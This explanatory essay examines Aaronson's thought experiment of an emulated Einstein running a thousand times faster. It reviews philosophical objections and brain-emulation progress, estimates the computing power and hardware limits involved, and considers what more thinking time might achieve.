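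Penrose also proposed that quantum states collapse through a gravity-related process that no computer can reproduce. He suggested that neurons use this process through microtubules, which form part of a cell's internal skeleton. If he is right, Aaronson pointed out, even a quantum computer could not emulate Einstein. But calculations by the physicist Max Tegmark and others indicate that the delicate quantum states Penrose's theory needs would almost certainly not last long enough in a warm, wet brain. Microtubules are also common in cells of all kinds, and Aaronson knew of no clear evidence that they respond to quantum gravity. Others have continued to work along Penrose's lines. *Turing Machines cannot simulate the human mind* (2022), for example, considers whether a series of quantum collapses could compute sequences that no Turing machine can.

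Penrose's objection would be fatal if correct, because it concerns what a computer can do as well as what it can feel. Aaronson complained that Penrose does not keep to the question of what a computer can do. When critics ask about a program that reproduces a mathematician's answers from a gigantic lookup table, Penrose replies that the program would not really understand why the answers were true. That is a claim about inner experience, like saying that no computer will ever appreciate the taste of fresh strawberries, and it doesn't depend on Gödel's theorem.

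A computer could also print everything Einstein wrote from a lookup table, because it is a finite amount of text. Nick Drozd, another commenter under the debate, similarly said that relativity is ultimately a set of sentences that a computer could come up with. That doesn't explain how the computer would pick out the right sentences. But Penrose's evidence is mathematicians' insight into the consistency of arithmetic, and he would need some reason to think that Einstein also found his theories by uncomputable means.

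Chalmers also replies that if the brain does exploit some exotic physical process, engineers could build an artificial device that exploits it too. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus denied that the brain works by following symbolic rules, and Chalmers similarly replies that an artificial system need not follow them either. These replies defend Chalmers's conclusion, because he counts any kind of artificial system as AI. They do less to defend Aaronson's, because a program can move to a faster computer, but a device that depends on a particular physical process may have to run at that process's speed.

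### Searle and simulated rain

John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, was willing to suppose that a program could behave exactly like a person, but he denied that it would therefore have a mind. In his best-known example, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers notes in Chinese by following a rulebook. His answers satisfy the people outside, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle held that real understanding comes from the brain's "biological causal powers", a phrase Aaronson quotes with some impatience.

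In the comments under the debate, James Cross made the related point that simulated rain isn't wet. Aaronson answered with a line from a standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig that simulated multiplication is multiplication. The question is then whether consciousness is more like rain or multiplication. Another commenter, Lorraine Ford, denied that computers even multiply, arguing that they handle only patterns of voltage that stand for numbers. Aaronson replied that people who multiply with pen and paper also handle only symbols, and everyone agrees that they are multiplying.

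Whatever the answer is for consciousness, theoretical physics is like multiplication. A proof by a simulated mathematician is a proof, and human physicists could check the emulation's equations against the orbit of Mercury without first deciding whether it understood them. Chalmers therefore sets Searle's objection aside by measuring intelligence entirely by behaviour. He thinks that systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. (He also believes that a system with the brain's internal computational structure would have a mind, but his argument doesn't depend on it.)

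Searle's objection casts doubt on whether the computer would be conscious, but not on whether it could behave as a brain does. If he is right, we would have to describe the scenario differently. Nobody would experience the long waits for replies from the physicists outside, and a "subjective year" would mean only the amount of thinking a person would do in a year.

An objection about consciousness can become one about behaviour, however, if consciousness lets brains do something that computers can't. *Emulation Argument For Human-Level AI*, a short entry on the Alignment Forum, describes the most debated premise as the claim that an emulation could be conscious or that consciousness isn't fundamental to human intelligence. The thought experiment depends on the second part, that consciousness isn't fundamental to intelligence. David Pearce, a philosopher who commented under the debate, rejected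 that part. He argued that the brain's ability to bind many sensations into one unified experience gives it computational power that no classical computer can match, so an emulated Einstein would be "an invincibly ignorant zombie". Aaronson reasonably asked what could make him so confident, since Pearce himself called it controversial how brains do this.

Cross suggested that consciousness might depend on wave-like processes in the brain, perhaps in the electromagnetic field that neurons generate. Aaronson asked what would stop a digital computer from simulating those waves to any accuracy. Engineers routinely simulate electromagnetic fields, so the suggestion gives an emulation more detail to include but doesn't show that a computer would fail.

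Chalmers thought the most important remaining objection was a strong form of dualism, on which something nonphysical acts on the brain. He has some sympathy with milder forms of dualism about consciousness but saw little evidence for this one. He wrote that even if consciousness helps to cause behaviour, there isn't much reason to think a machine couldn't emulate its role. He did not consider the matter entirely settled.

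### A body and a world

Another objection is that brains don't think on their own. In *David Chalmers* (2010), a blog post about Chalmers's paper, the blogger appeals to the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's account of feelings and emotions, both of which require a body. The blogger concludes that a mind without a body would have no personal identity, and so no consciousness as we know it. Even if this is true, the emulation might still be good at physics.

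A commenter on Aaronson's blog who used the name "dubious" wondered how much of Einstein's work depended on his surroundings, such as noticing a particular thing on a particular day. If it depended heavily on them, even a perfect simulation of his brain would need a world to live in and learn from, perhaps with other intelligent beings in it.

Aaronson's scenario already allowed for a simulated study and, if necessary, a simulated body. Another commenter, Bill Benzon, pointed out that more than a hundred chemicals carry signals between neurons, and doubted that anyone could recover their concentrations at every synapse of a preserved brain. These are good reasons to expect a very expensive project. But glands obey physical laws just as neurons do, so a computer that can simulate neurons can simulate glands too. Aaronson was therefore fair to leave the burden of proof with his opponents in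 an argument about what is possible, though anyone who proposed to build such a simulation would have to show that it worked.

An adult physicist may not need much of a body. Stephen Hawking did physics for decades while almost completely paralysed, although he kept his senses, hormones and colleagues. The surroundings are harder to supply. In his 1905 paper on relativity, Einstein thanked his friend Michele Besso for his help, and simulating an equally helpful Besso would require a second emulation. Without him, the simulated Einstein might find relativity later than Aaronson's timetable allows, or in a different form. So this objection bears on behaviour, but it chiefly weakens the prediction that the emulation would repeat Einstein's career on schedule, and it gives no reason to think that a computer could not have his talent.

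### Copying one particular brain

Aaronson himself raised the objection with the most interesting physics. Nine years before the debate, he examined whether quantum mechanics might prevent anyone from copying a particular living brain. Turing had raised a similar worry in a 1951 radio talk. He said that a computer could behave like a brain only if calculation could in principle predict the brain's behaviour, and that the astronomer Arthur Eddington had argued that quantum indeterminacy makes such prediction impossible.

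Ordinary quantum randomness is not a serious obstacle. If events in the brain follow known probabilities, a computer with a random number generator can follow the same ones, and it will then produce something that Einstein might well have said. Aaronson was concerned instead with how a copyist could learn the brain's starting state. The no-cloning theorem says that no physical process can duplicate an unknown quantum state. The simplest case is a qubit, a two-level quantum system whose state is α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where the numbers α and β can take a continuous range of values. Two copies of it would together have the state

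α²|00⟩ + αβ|01⟩ + αβ|10⟩ + β²|11⟩

Because quantum mechanics is linear, a machine that correctly copies |0⟩ and |1⟩ must turn α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ into α|00⟩ + β|11⟩, which is not two copies of the original state unless α or β is zero. Measuring the qubit first doesn't help, because a measurement gives only one bit of information and destroys the rest.

This matters to brains only if such tiny details can affect what people do. In a scenario Aaronson described, a single photon reaches the brain and slightly shifts a few molecules near one of the channels that let sodium into a neuron. The channel opens, the neuron fires and other neurons follow. The philosopher Mark Balaguer asked several neuroscientists whether the apparent randomness of these channels comes from quantum mechanics or from ordinary molecular jostling. They told him either that nobody knows or that the question lies outside neuroscience.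 Aaronson supposed that some of the quantum states involved go back to the beginning of the universe without leaving any larger trace that a predictor could have read. He called qubits in such states "freebits". If freebits influence people's choices, nobody could calculate even the probabilities of what a particular person will do.

Aaronson said he was sceptical of this picture and claimed only that it was sensible and testable. In the same essay he called the people who expect to copy minds into computers the "scientific conservatives", because they follow conventional views about physics and the brain to their conclusion. If copying is impossible, he wanted to know which physical fact makes it so.

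If freebits exist and influence people's choices, nobody could make a program that was sure to say whatever Einstein would say, and Aaronson's 2022 scenario would fail as he worded it. But Aaronson said explicitly that freebits would not stop a digital computer from passing the Turing test, in which a machine has to convince people in conversation that it is human. He even thought that someone might build a "mockup" of a person that fooled close friends and relatives for decades. Freebits would instead threaten personal identity, and that would matter a great deal to someone who hoped to survive death as a program, or to travel to Mars as a radio signal and have a machine there build a new body.

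It would matter much less to physics. Einstein's talent lasted for years while heat jostled the molecules of his brain and his body replaced many of them, so the talent can't have depended on the exact microscopic state of his brain at any one moment.

### A different mind, equally able

Perhaps nobody can ever copy Einstein, because of either quantum mechanics or the warm formaldehyde. A newly invented mind, unlike Einstein's, has no past existence to prove that it is possible. But his life still shows that matter can form a brain that discovers relativity. The obstacles to copying concern reading the details out of one particular brain, and they don't prevent a computer from running a program for a similar brain that never existed. Aaronson himself distinguished in 2013 between simulating a particular brain and simulating "some brain-like entity". The existence proof therefore still holds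 if it refers to a mind as able as Einstein's rather than a copy of him.

Without a scan to copy, engineers would have to find a suitable program some other way. Chalmers has a second argument that they could. Evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. They might breed programs through variation and selection, or give a learning algorithm the right sort of environment. Chalmers thought writing the whole program by hand was unlikely to succeed.

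Chalmers admits that evolution may have needed enormous luck to produce human intelligence, or a history too complicated for anyone to repeat. Our existence is poor evidence against this, because anyone who can ask the question must live on a planet where evolution produced intelligence. Still, luck affects how hard it is to find a program that does what a human brain does, not whether one could exist.

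The change also makes it harder to say when the engineers have succeeded. A copy of Einstein is as good at physics as Einstein was, but a different mind has to be tested, for instance on whether it can derive relativity from the physics of 1904. This brings back part of Pinker's demand for a criterion of intelligence, but it doesn't require a definition of general intelligence. Chalmers shows that his own argument works without one if it refers to specific abilities, such as programming, that people can compare between systems. For a replacement Einstein, the relevant ability is finding physical theories.

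### Possible at what price?

These arguments don't show when such a machine might exist or how much it would cost. The physical Church–Turing thesis guarantees only that a simulation would finish eventually. A program that took a million years to simulate one second of Einstein's thought would satisfy the thesis, but it couldn't make him think faster.

A lookup table that stored a reply to every possible message of 1,000 characters in an alphabet of 30 symbols would need about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ entries. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so nobody could ever build the table, even though it is easy to describe. An emulation of the brain would be far more compact, though the computing power it needed would depend on how much detail it had to include. If thinking relied on large, long-lasting quantum states, an ordinary computer might need exponentially more time to simulate it. Aaronson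 considered the evidence overwhelming that, at the scale most relevant to neuroscience, the brain computes and stores information classically. If he is right, an emulation would avoid that slowdown.

Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI by any method within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100. He had the impression that most neuroscientists found the forecasts based on brain emulation too optimistic.

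## How close is brain emulation, and how much faster could an emulation run?

By late 2026 nobody had emulated the brain of any animal, not even a worm with 300 neurons. Scientists had run simulations with as many neurons as a human brain, but these were crude and at least 65 times slower than a real brain. Neither fact refutes Aaronson's existence proof, but his second premise depends on what hardware can do. For a machine the size of a data centre, a speedup of 1,000 times is close to the limit.

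### The steps of an emulation

The standard plan for emulating a brain has six steps. It comes from Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a technical report that grew out of a workshop in Oxford.

1. Preserve the brain with chemicals, so that its fine structure stays in place.
2. Scan it, usually by cutting it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photographing each slice with an electron microscope.
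3. Reconstruct the wiring by tracing every neuron through the stack of images and finding its synapses, the contacts where one neuron signals to another. The finished wiring diagram is a connectome.
4. Assign each neuron and synapse its behaviour, such as how strongly the synapse acts and how it changes with use.
5. Simulate the whole network, along with some kind of body and surroundings.
6. Validate the result against the original.

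Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation from a mere simulation. Suppose the brain is in state x(t) at time t, receives input I and produces output O:

x(t + 1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

The rule f determines how the brain's state changes from one moment to the next. A program simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if its own rule is also the same as f, apart from how it labels the states. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. By this standard, a language model trained on everything Einstein wrote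 would be a simulation of him.

An emulation could not track the original brain exactly for long. Even a network of three neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny errors grow until the copy and the original do different things. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The copy would then do something the original might well have done.

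Like Aaronson, they assume that an emulation needs no theory of how the brain works as a whole, only a database of its parts and the local rules by which those parts affect each other. But most of the difficulty is in finding those rules.

### How far each step has come

The figures below come mainly from Zanichelli and colleagues, who interviewed specialists and reviewed the work on five species. (The fifth is the larval zebrafish.)

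| | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Activity recorded | Typical advanced model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | All, in several animals | About half the neurons at once | 136 neurons steering a simulated body |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | All, in one female brain and one male nervous system | Nearly the whole brain, but without separating every cell | 127,400 simple neurons, tested on feeding and grooming |
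| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% | Up to a million neurons at once, twice a second | Patches of visual cortex with about 230,000 neurons |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, under a millionth | About 100 neurons at once from a single probe | 86 billion simple neurons with estimated wiring |

Preserving, scanning and tracing now work well for small brains, and the fly is the best example. In 2024, hundreds of researchers and volunteers completed a map of a female fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, according to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука. Google, the Janelia Research Campus and other partners also mapped a male's brain and central nervous system, as Januszewski and Jain (2026) describe in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's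 brain map is advancing neuroscience*. That map has about 166,700 neurons according to Popular AI's *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (2026), and more than 300 million connections according to International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*. Hobbyists soon used the male's wiring to play Doom and trade Bitcoin, but this is poor evidence about flies, since almost any network can play a game if someone chooses which outputs press which buttons.

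Mammalian brains are much harder to map. In the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex that one consortium mapped, people have checked and corrected only about 2% of the neurons. The human sample contains about 16,000 cells, and the team had corrected 104 of them when it released the data. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of a whole human brain would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, or two to three billion terabytes. They also cite an estimate that scanning it within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes.

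Cost estimates are falling quickly, though. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, a co-author of the 2025 report recalls that in 2023 the Wellcome Trust expected the human checking alone to cost $7 billion to $21 billion for one mouse brain, and the whole project to take up to 17 years. He now thinks about $100 million and five years would be enough. The saving would come from three techniques: swelling the tissue so that cheaper light microscopes can image it, labelling neurons with coloured proteins so that they are easier to trace, and using software that corrects its own tracing errors. Nobody has yet combined these techniques at the scale of a whole mouse brain, so his figure is a forecast. He expects the first human emulation within the next few decades, but not within the next few years.

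Methods for recording living brains are improving more slowly, and modellers need recordings to learn how the mapped neurons behave. No one has recorded every spike, the brief electrical pulse that most neurons use to signal, from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Air-filled tubes in the fly's brain distort the image, and light scatters too much in a mouse's brain to show single cells more than about 1.5 millimetres deep. Human recordings come only from patients with electrodes in their brains. Wiring maps of large brains may therefore arrive long before anyone can record the same brains in action. The summary *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) identifies experimental data as the main barrier to better models, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

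### Why a wiring diagram is not an emulation

Biologists published the worm's wiring diagram in 1986. According to Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains*, scientists have been trying to simulate the worm for more than 25 years with little success. OpenWorm, a volunteer project started in 2011, has a simulated worm that can crawl but can't learn or find its way by smell. A newer model, BAAIWorm, has fewer than half of a real worm's neurons and zigzags towards a chemical much as real worms do.

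A wiring diagram shows which neurons touch and how often. It doesn't show how strong each contact is, how the contact changes with learning, or how a chemical such as octopamine alters the responses of many neurons as it spreads through the network. These omissions matter even in the worm. Researchers stimulated single worm neurons with light and measured the effect on others, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often took routes that the wiring didn't predict, because neurons also release chemicals that act at a distance from the synapses. The wiring also varies between worms, and as many as 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between two of the same age.

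The best-known model of the fly's brain shows how much modellers have to add. Philip Shiu and colleagues published it in 2024. They treated each neuron as a small leaky battery whose voltage V follows

τ dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + RI

Here I is the incoming current, R the resistance of the cell's membrane, V₀ the resting voltage and τ the time the voltage takes to leak away. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V resets. According to Троицкий вариант — Наука, every neuron in the model has the same threshold, resistance and τ, because nobody could measure these values cell by cell. The map shows only which neurons connect to which, and through how many contacts. A machine-learning program predicts from the images which chemical each neuron uses.

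The modellers had one number left to adjust, the strength of a single contact. They set it so that firing the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second drove the neuron that extends the fly's proboscis to about 80% of its maximum rate. The model then got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right, according to a report by Zanichelli and colleagues, including Shiu. This suggests that wiring alone explains a good deal about some behaviours. But the tests concerned feeding and grooming, which rely on fairly direct pathways from the senses to the muscles. The model brain is silent unless someone stimulates it, and it never learns. On the usual view of memory, Einstein's knowledge of physics lay largely in the strengths of his synapses, so a model that only counted contacts would probably lose much of it.

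Some of the missing information may be visible in the images. In experiments on mouse cortex, the size of a synapse reliably predicted its strength. Biologists may be able to learn enough such rules from small animals to infer the behaviour of a large brain from its structure. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026) argues for trying this on the worm first. That seems sensible, since a method that fails on the worm's 300 neurons is unlikely to work on the 86 billion in a human brain.

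In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fruit fly. Its video shows a virtual fly that walks, grooms, turns towards a smell and eats. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the brain model builds on the one by Shiu and colleagues, and Eon had not released what it added, the link between brain and body. Without access to that link, outsiders can't tell how much of the fly's behaviour comes from the brain model and how much from the engineers who translated its output into movements. Eon also plans to emulate a mouse within two years, which looks very optimistic because nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain.

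Researchers have hardly begun to validate brain emulations. In one benchmark, a program receives ten seconds of recorded neural activity from a zebrafish larva and must predict the next thirty seconds for more than 70,000 neurons. Some researchers would rather test behaviour, for instance whether a virtual animal copes with a new environment as a real one would. Programs trained only on recordings from 284 worms can predict the worms' neural activity about 20 seconds ahead. Predicting two minutes ahead would require recordings from an estimated 8,400 worms.

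### Einstein's preserved brain

Einstein's brain could not have been emulated even if it had been kept in cold formaldehyde, although Aaronson blamed warm formaldehyde for the loss of its neural structure. The pathologist, Thomas Harvey, removed the brain several hours after Einstein's death in 1955, and dying cells start to break down much sooner than that. He later cut it into about 240 blocks and gave pieces to various researchers. A connectome requires an unbroken series of slices, because someone tracing a fibre who loses it for even a short distance may join it to the wrong neighbour. Even the human sample in the table, which came from a living patient during epilepsy surgery, takes experts hours per neuron to trace.

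Even perfect slices of Einstein's brain would not show how his neurons behaved. Nobody recorded their activity while he was alive, so an emulator would have to infer all of it from the brain's structure, which nobody can yet do even for a worm.

### How much computing power would it take?

How fast an emulation could run depends first on how much arithmetic a brain requires, and estimates vary enormously.

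Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, is the most thorough attempt at an estimate. He measured computing power in FLOP/s, the number of additions or multiplications a machine performs each second. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough to do the brain's tasks, given the right software, and saw a less than 10% chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed. These estimates are for matching the brain's performance by any method, and an emulation would probably need more computing power because it has to follow the brain's own method.

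The 2008 roadmap's estimates of the computing power needed for emulation range from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s, depending on the level of detail. Simulating a network of simple spiking neurons takes about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Simulating the electrical behaviour of each branch of each neuron takes about 10²², and also tracking the distribution of protein complexes inside the cells takes 10³⁰.

Zanichelli and colleagues use models that need less computation. For the mouse, they allow between 0.3 million and 4 million FLOP/s per neuron. At the same rate, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would need between 3 × 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

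The American supercomputer El Capitan runs at about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Colossus, the cluster that Elon Musk's company xAI built with 100,000 Nvidia chips, could in theory reach 10²⁰ at the lower numerical precision that AI programs use. Companies have built larger sites since, so 10²¹ is a reasonable guess for the theoretical peak of the largest in late 2026. The last column compares each thousandfold speed-up with a 10²¹ FLOP/s machine.

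| Estimate | FLOP/s at normal speed | FLOP/s at 1,000 times | Machines of 10²¹ FLOP/s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸ | 0.001 |
| Mouse figures scaled up | 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ | 3 × 10¹⁹ to 3 × 10²⁰ | 0.03 to 0.3 |
| Roadmap, spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 10²¹ | 1 |
| Carlsmith, very probably enough | 10²¹ | 10²⁴ | 1,000 |
| Roadmap, detailed electrical behaviour | 10²² | 10²⁵ | 10,000 |
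| Roadmap, protein complexes | 10³⁰ | 10³³ | 1,000,000,000,000 |

If simple neuron models are good enough, one very large machine has the raw arithmetic capacity to run a sped-up Einstein. If they are not, it could fall short by a factor of a thousand or more. No one knows which row is right, and experiments on small animals are the most likely way to find out. The models behind the low estimates in the second row leave out long-term changes in synapses, so an Einstein emulated that way could not form new memories and could hardly make use of a thousand years.

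### The factor of two million

People who expect very fast minds often point out that signals in computers travel about two million times faster than signals in nerves. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 100 metres a second. In cables and optical fibres, signals travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, or 200 million metres a second:

200,000,000 ÷ 100 = 2,000,000

A computer with exactly the same layout and size as a brain could run about two million times faster than the brain if it only had to pass signals along. At that rate, Einstein's ten years of work on general relativity would take less than three minutes.

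But computers that can simulate a brain are much bigger than a brain. A human brain is about 167 millimetres long, so the fastest nerve signals, at 100 metres a second, cross it in 1.7 thousandths of a second. To run a thousand times faster, a computer would have to get a signal across in 1.7 millionths of a second, enough time for a signal in a cable to cover about 330 metres. That is roughly the length of a large data centre, so its size alone reduces the factor of two million to about a thousand. Most fibres inside the brain are slower than 100 metres a second, so the machine could be larger. If the brain's signals travelled at 10 metres a second, it could be ten times as long.

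Switches and software add to the delay caused by distance, and a message between chips in different racks usually takes a microsecond or more. A simulation typically advances the brain in steps of a millisecond or less. At 1,000 times normal speed, a one-millisecond step has to finish in one microsecond, and in that time every chip must update its neurons and send the others a record of which ones fired. Engineers can ease the problem by placing closely connected neurons on the same chip. Signals between distant brain regions also take many milliseconds to arrive in a real brain, so the messages that represent them can take longer than one step. Adding more chips doesn't solve the problem, because it makes the machine larger and increases the number of messages.

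Memory speed is another limit. Chips' peak arithmetic speed has grown about threefold every two years, while the speed of fetching data from memory has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. Engineers call this gap the memory wall. At the 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron that Zanichelli and colleagues allow for the mouse, a human brain would need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes. El Capitan has more memory than that, so it could store the brain, but reading the data quickly enough would be difficult.

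A recent Nvidia chip, the Blackwell Ultra, holds 288 gigabytes and can read about 8 terabytes a second, so it takes 36 milliseconds to read its whole memory once. If each neuron fires once per second of brain time, which is within the normal range, and the program reads a synapse's data each time a signal reaches it, then the chips must read all the synapse data once per second of brain time. At 1,000 times normal speed, that second lasts one millisecond, in which a chip can read only 8 gigabytes, so the engineers could use just one thirty-sixth of its memory. They would need 160,000 to 320,000 chips instead of 4,500 to 9,000, and more in practice, because the data for each signal are scattered around the memory, which makes them slower to read.

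Power and heat also limit how fast an emulation can run. Running one a thousand times faster takes about a thousand times the power, because each subjective second still uses about the same amount of energy. Good AI chips use roughly half a trillionth of a joule per operation. At that rate, 10²¹ FLOP/s takes 500 megawatts before cooling, about the output of a medium-sized power station, whereas Einstein's brain ran on about 20 watts. At 10²⁵ FLOP/s the power would be 5 terawatts, more than the world's average electricity generation. Heat is also why the clock speeds of ordinary processors have barely risen since the mid-2000s. Manufacturers have put more processors side by side instead, which suits a brain simulation until the processors spend most of their time waiting for each other.

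These limits conflict, because a machine has to be compact for signals to cross it quickly but spread out for heat to escape. A living brain avoids the conflict by running slowly and using very little power. Better hardware could move the limits a long way, since the brain thinks on 20 watts, not hundreds of megawatts. But there is no guarantee that engineers can make any system they like run a thousand times faster.

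### How fast brain simulations run today

Actual simulations run far slower than the arithmetic suggests. The largest in the 2025 report had 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses and ran on 14,012 graphics processors. Its makers estimated the wiring from ordinary brain scans and tuned the model to match blood-flow signals. It ran between 65 and 119 times slower than real time, depending on how often the neurons fired. An earlier Japanese simulation of a human-scale cerebellum, the part of the brain that helps coordinate movement, ran 578 times slower than real time. Even at the fastest of these speeds, the emulated Einstein would need 650 calendar years to do the ten years of work that led to general relativity.

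A simulation that runs 65 times slower than life would have to speed up 65,000-fold to run 1,000 times faster than life. At the growth rates above, this would take about 20 years if its speed improved at the same rate as peak arithmetic, about 47 years if it improved at the same rate as memory, and about 66 years if it improved at the same rate as the links between chips. Larger clusters and better software could shorten these times, and a more realistic brain model would lengthen them.

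Smaller networks run much faster. Modellers often test their computers' speed on a standard model of a square millimetre of cortex, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. Ordinary server processors can now run it slightly faster than real time, and in 2023 Kauth and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University ran it at about 20 times real time on a cluster of reconfigurable chips.

BrainScaleS, a system from Heidelberg University, takes a different approach called neuromorphic hardware. Each artificial neuron is a physical circuit whose voltage follows nearly the same equation as the voltage across a real neuron's membrane. The circuit is tiny and charges quickly, so it runs faster than a real neuron, and it doesn't have to fetch its state from a distant memory. The first version had some 200,000 neurons on each silicon wafer and ran about 10,000 times faster than biology. The second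 runs about 1,000 times faster than biology.

| System | Neurons | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|
| Human-scale cerebellum on a supercomputer | 68 billion | 1/578 |
| Human-scale brain on graphics processors | 86 billion | 1/119 to 1/65 |
| Patch of cortex on server processors | 77,000 | just over 1 |
| Patch of cortex on reconfigurable chips | 77,000 | about 20 |
| One second-generation BrainScaleS chip | 512 | about 1,000 |

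Engineers have therefore already run artificial neurons at Aaronson's speedup factor, but each chip had only 512 neurons and about 131,000 synapses. The human neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has around 164 trillion synapses, which would fill more than a billion such chips. Signals between the chips would face the same delays as in any other large machine.

### How fast language models are

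Today's AI systems, which are not emulations, already produce text faster than people do. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average about three-quarters of an English word. Commercial models in 2026 typically produce between 50 and a few hundred tokens a second, and some produce 1,000 or more on specialised chips. People speak at about 150 words a minute and read silently at about 240. At 100 tokens a second, a model writes 4,500 words a minute, which is 30 times as fast as a person talks and about 19 times as fast as a person reads. At 1,000 tokens a second, these factors become 300 and about 190.

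Models take in text faster still, because they can process a document's words in parallel. A 75,000-word book takes a person more than five hours to read. A model may get through it in ten to thirty seconds, which is roughly 600 to 1,900 times faster. Models write more slowly because each new token depends on the ones before it, and the chips have to reread a large part of the model from memory for each token. Operators can use each memory read to serve many users at once, which allows more conversations but doesn't make any one of them faster.

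Comparing these speeds with human thought is much harder. Einstein told the mathematician Jacques Hadamard that words did not seem to play any role in his thinking, and that he worked with images he could combine at will. Words per minute would therefore be a poor measure of what Aaronson wants to speed up. Tokens also differ in how much progress they represent. A model may write 20,000 tokens of working before it answers, which takes 200 seconds at 100 tokens a second. That is much faster than an expert who would need a week, but slower than one who would see the answer at a glance. The token rate also leaves out the time a model spends waiting for other programs and for people.

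## What would Einstein have found with a thousand more years?

Suppose engineers overcome every hardware problem and run the emulated Einstein for Aaronson's full year. The real Einstein lived about 51 years after 1904, so the emulation would get through the rest of his career in less than nineteen days. It would then have more than eleven months left, or about 950 subjective years. Pinker, Davis and several commenters doubted that it would find much in that time. They thought a genius is suited to certain problems, and that more time would not make him suited to others.

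### Einstein and Russell outside their best subjects

In the exchange Aaronson hosted, Pinker wrote that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein." He gave quantum physics and world affairs as examples. By his account, Einstein said in the early 1950s that only a world government could stop humanity from destroying itself. Pinker also imagined speeding up the philosopher Bertrand Russell. According to Pinker, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, Russell wanted it to threaten to bomb the Soviet Union unless the Soviets submitted to world government. Pinker doubted that anyone would call a machine superintelligent for giving such advice in seconds instead of years.

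A commenter called Ken defended Einstein. He argued that nuclear war will happen sooner or later as long as rival nations have nuclear weapons, and that Einstein had stated what it would take to prevent one without claiming to know how to achieve it. Russell is a better example for Pinker. By 1958, after the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb and both it and the United States had built hydrogen bombs, Russell was president of Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament. If those events changed his mind, as seems likely, more thinking would not have changed it. A Russell running at 1,000 times normal speed from 1945 would have had four thousand subjective years to refine his ultimatum before the first Soviet test.

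Quantum physics is a weaker example, because Einstein helped to found it. He won the Nobel Prize chiefly for his 1905 explanation of how light knocks electrons out of metal, which treated light as a stream of separate packets. The historian Diana Kormos-Buchwald says in Caltech's *Not a Lone Genius* that he was deeply embedded in the scientific community. He also influenced the physicists who completed the theory. According to the article, Erwin Schrödinger felt that his wave mechanics only worked out some of Einstein's ideas, and suggested they publish together. Werner Heisenberg traced his uncertainty relations to a conversation with Einstein in April 1926.

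Einstein's supposed failure was refusing to accept quantum mechanics as a complete theory. In 1935 he and two colleagues pointed out that it predicts strange correlations between distant particles, and concluded that something must be missing from it. Their argument was productive even though the conclusion was wrong. Experiments later confirmed the correlations, and quantum computing, Aaronson's own field, uses them. But Einstein kept his opinion until he died twenty years later. It took another physicist, John Bell, to find a way to test it in 1964, and experiments to show that Einstein was wrong.

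### Buried diamonds

4gravitons looked for evidence in Einstein's 76 years of life and noticed that he achieved little in the last few decades. He didn't blame age, since he thinks older physicists are not much worse at thinking than younger ones unless they have dementia. In his view, Einstein had the right background, temperament and interests to take other people's mathematics and treat it seriously as physics. Each success prepared him for the next, until his experience led him to a theory that was never going to work. 4gravitons suspected that any great physicist would stop making important discoveries at some point in a thousand years.

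Bill Benzon, who had commented under the debate, compared ideas to diamonds on his blog New Savanna. Diamonds are mostly found in one kind of rock, kimberlite, so a robot that digs a thousand times faster than a miner is valuable at a diamond mine and useless in Vermont. Benzon suggested that Einstein spent about ten years digging in kimberlite and then moved to Vermont, where a faster Einstein would have searched the same barren ground more thoroughly and found as little.

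Benzon added that success also depends on where a thinker starts. He imagined two equally skilled prospectors, one within 100 miles of a big deposit and the other more than 3,000 miles away, and asked who would find diamonds first. But if the distant prospector walks a thousand times faster, he covers 3,000 miles in the time the other walks three. Speed makes up for a bad starting position as long as the prospector sets off in a good direction or is willing to try many, but it doesn't help if he is sure the diamonds are somewhere they aren't.

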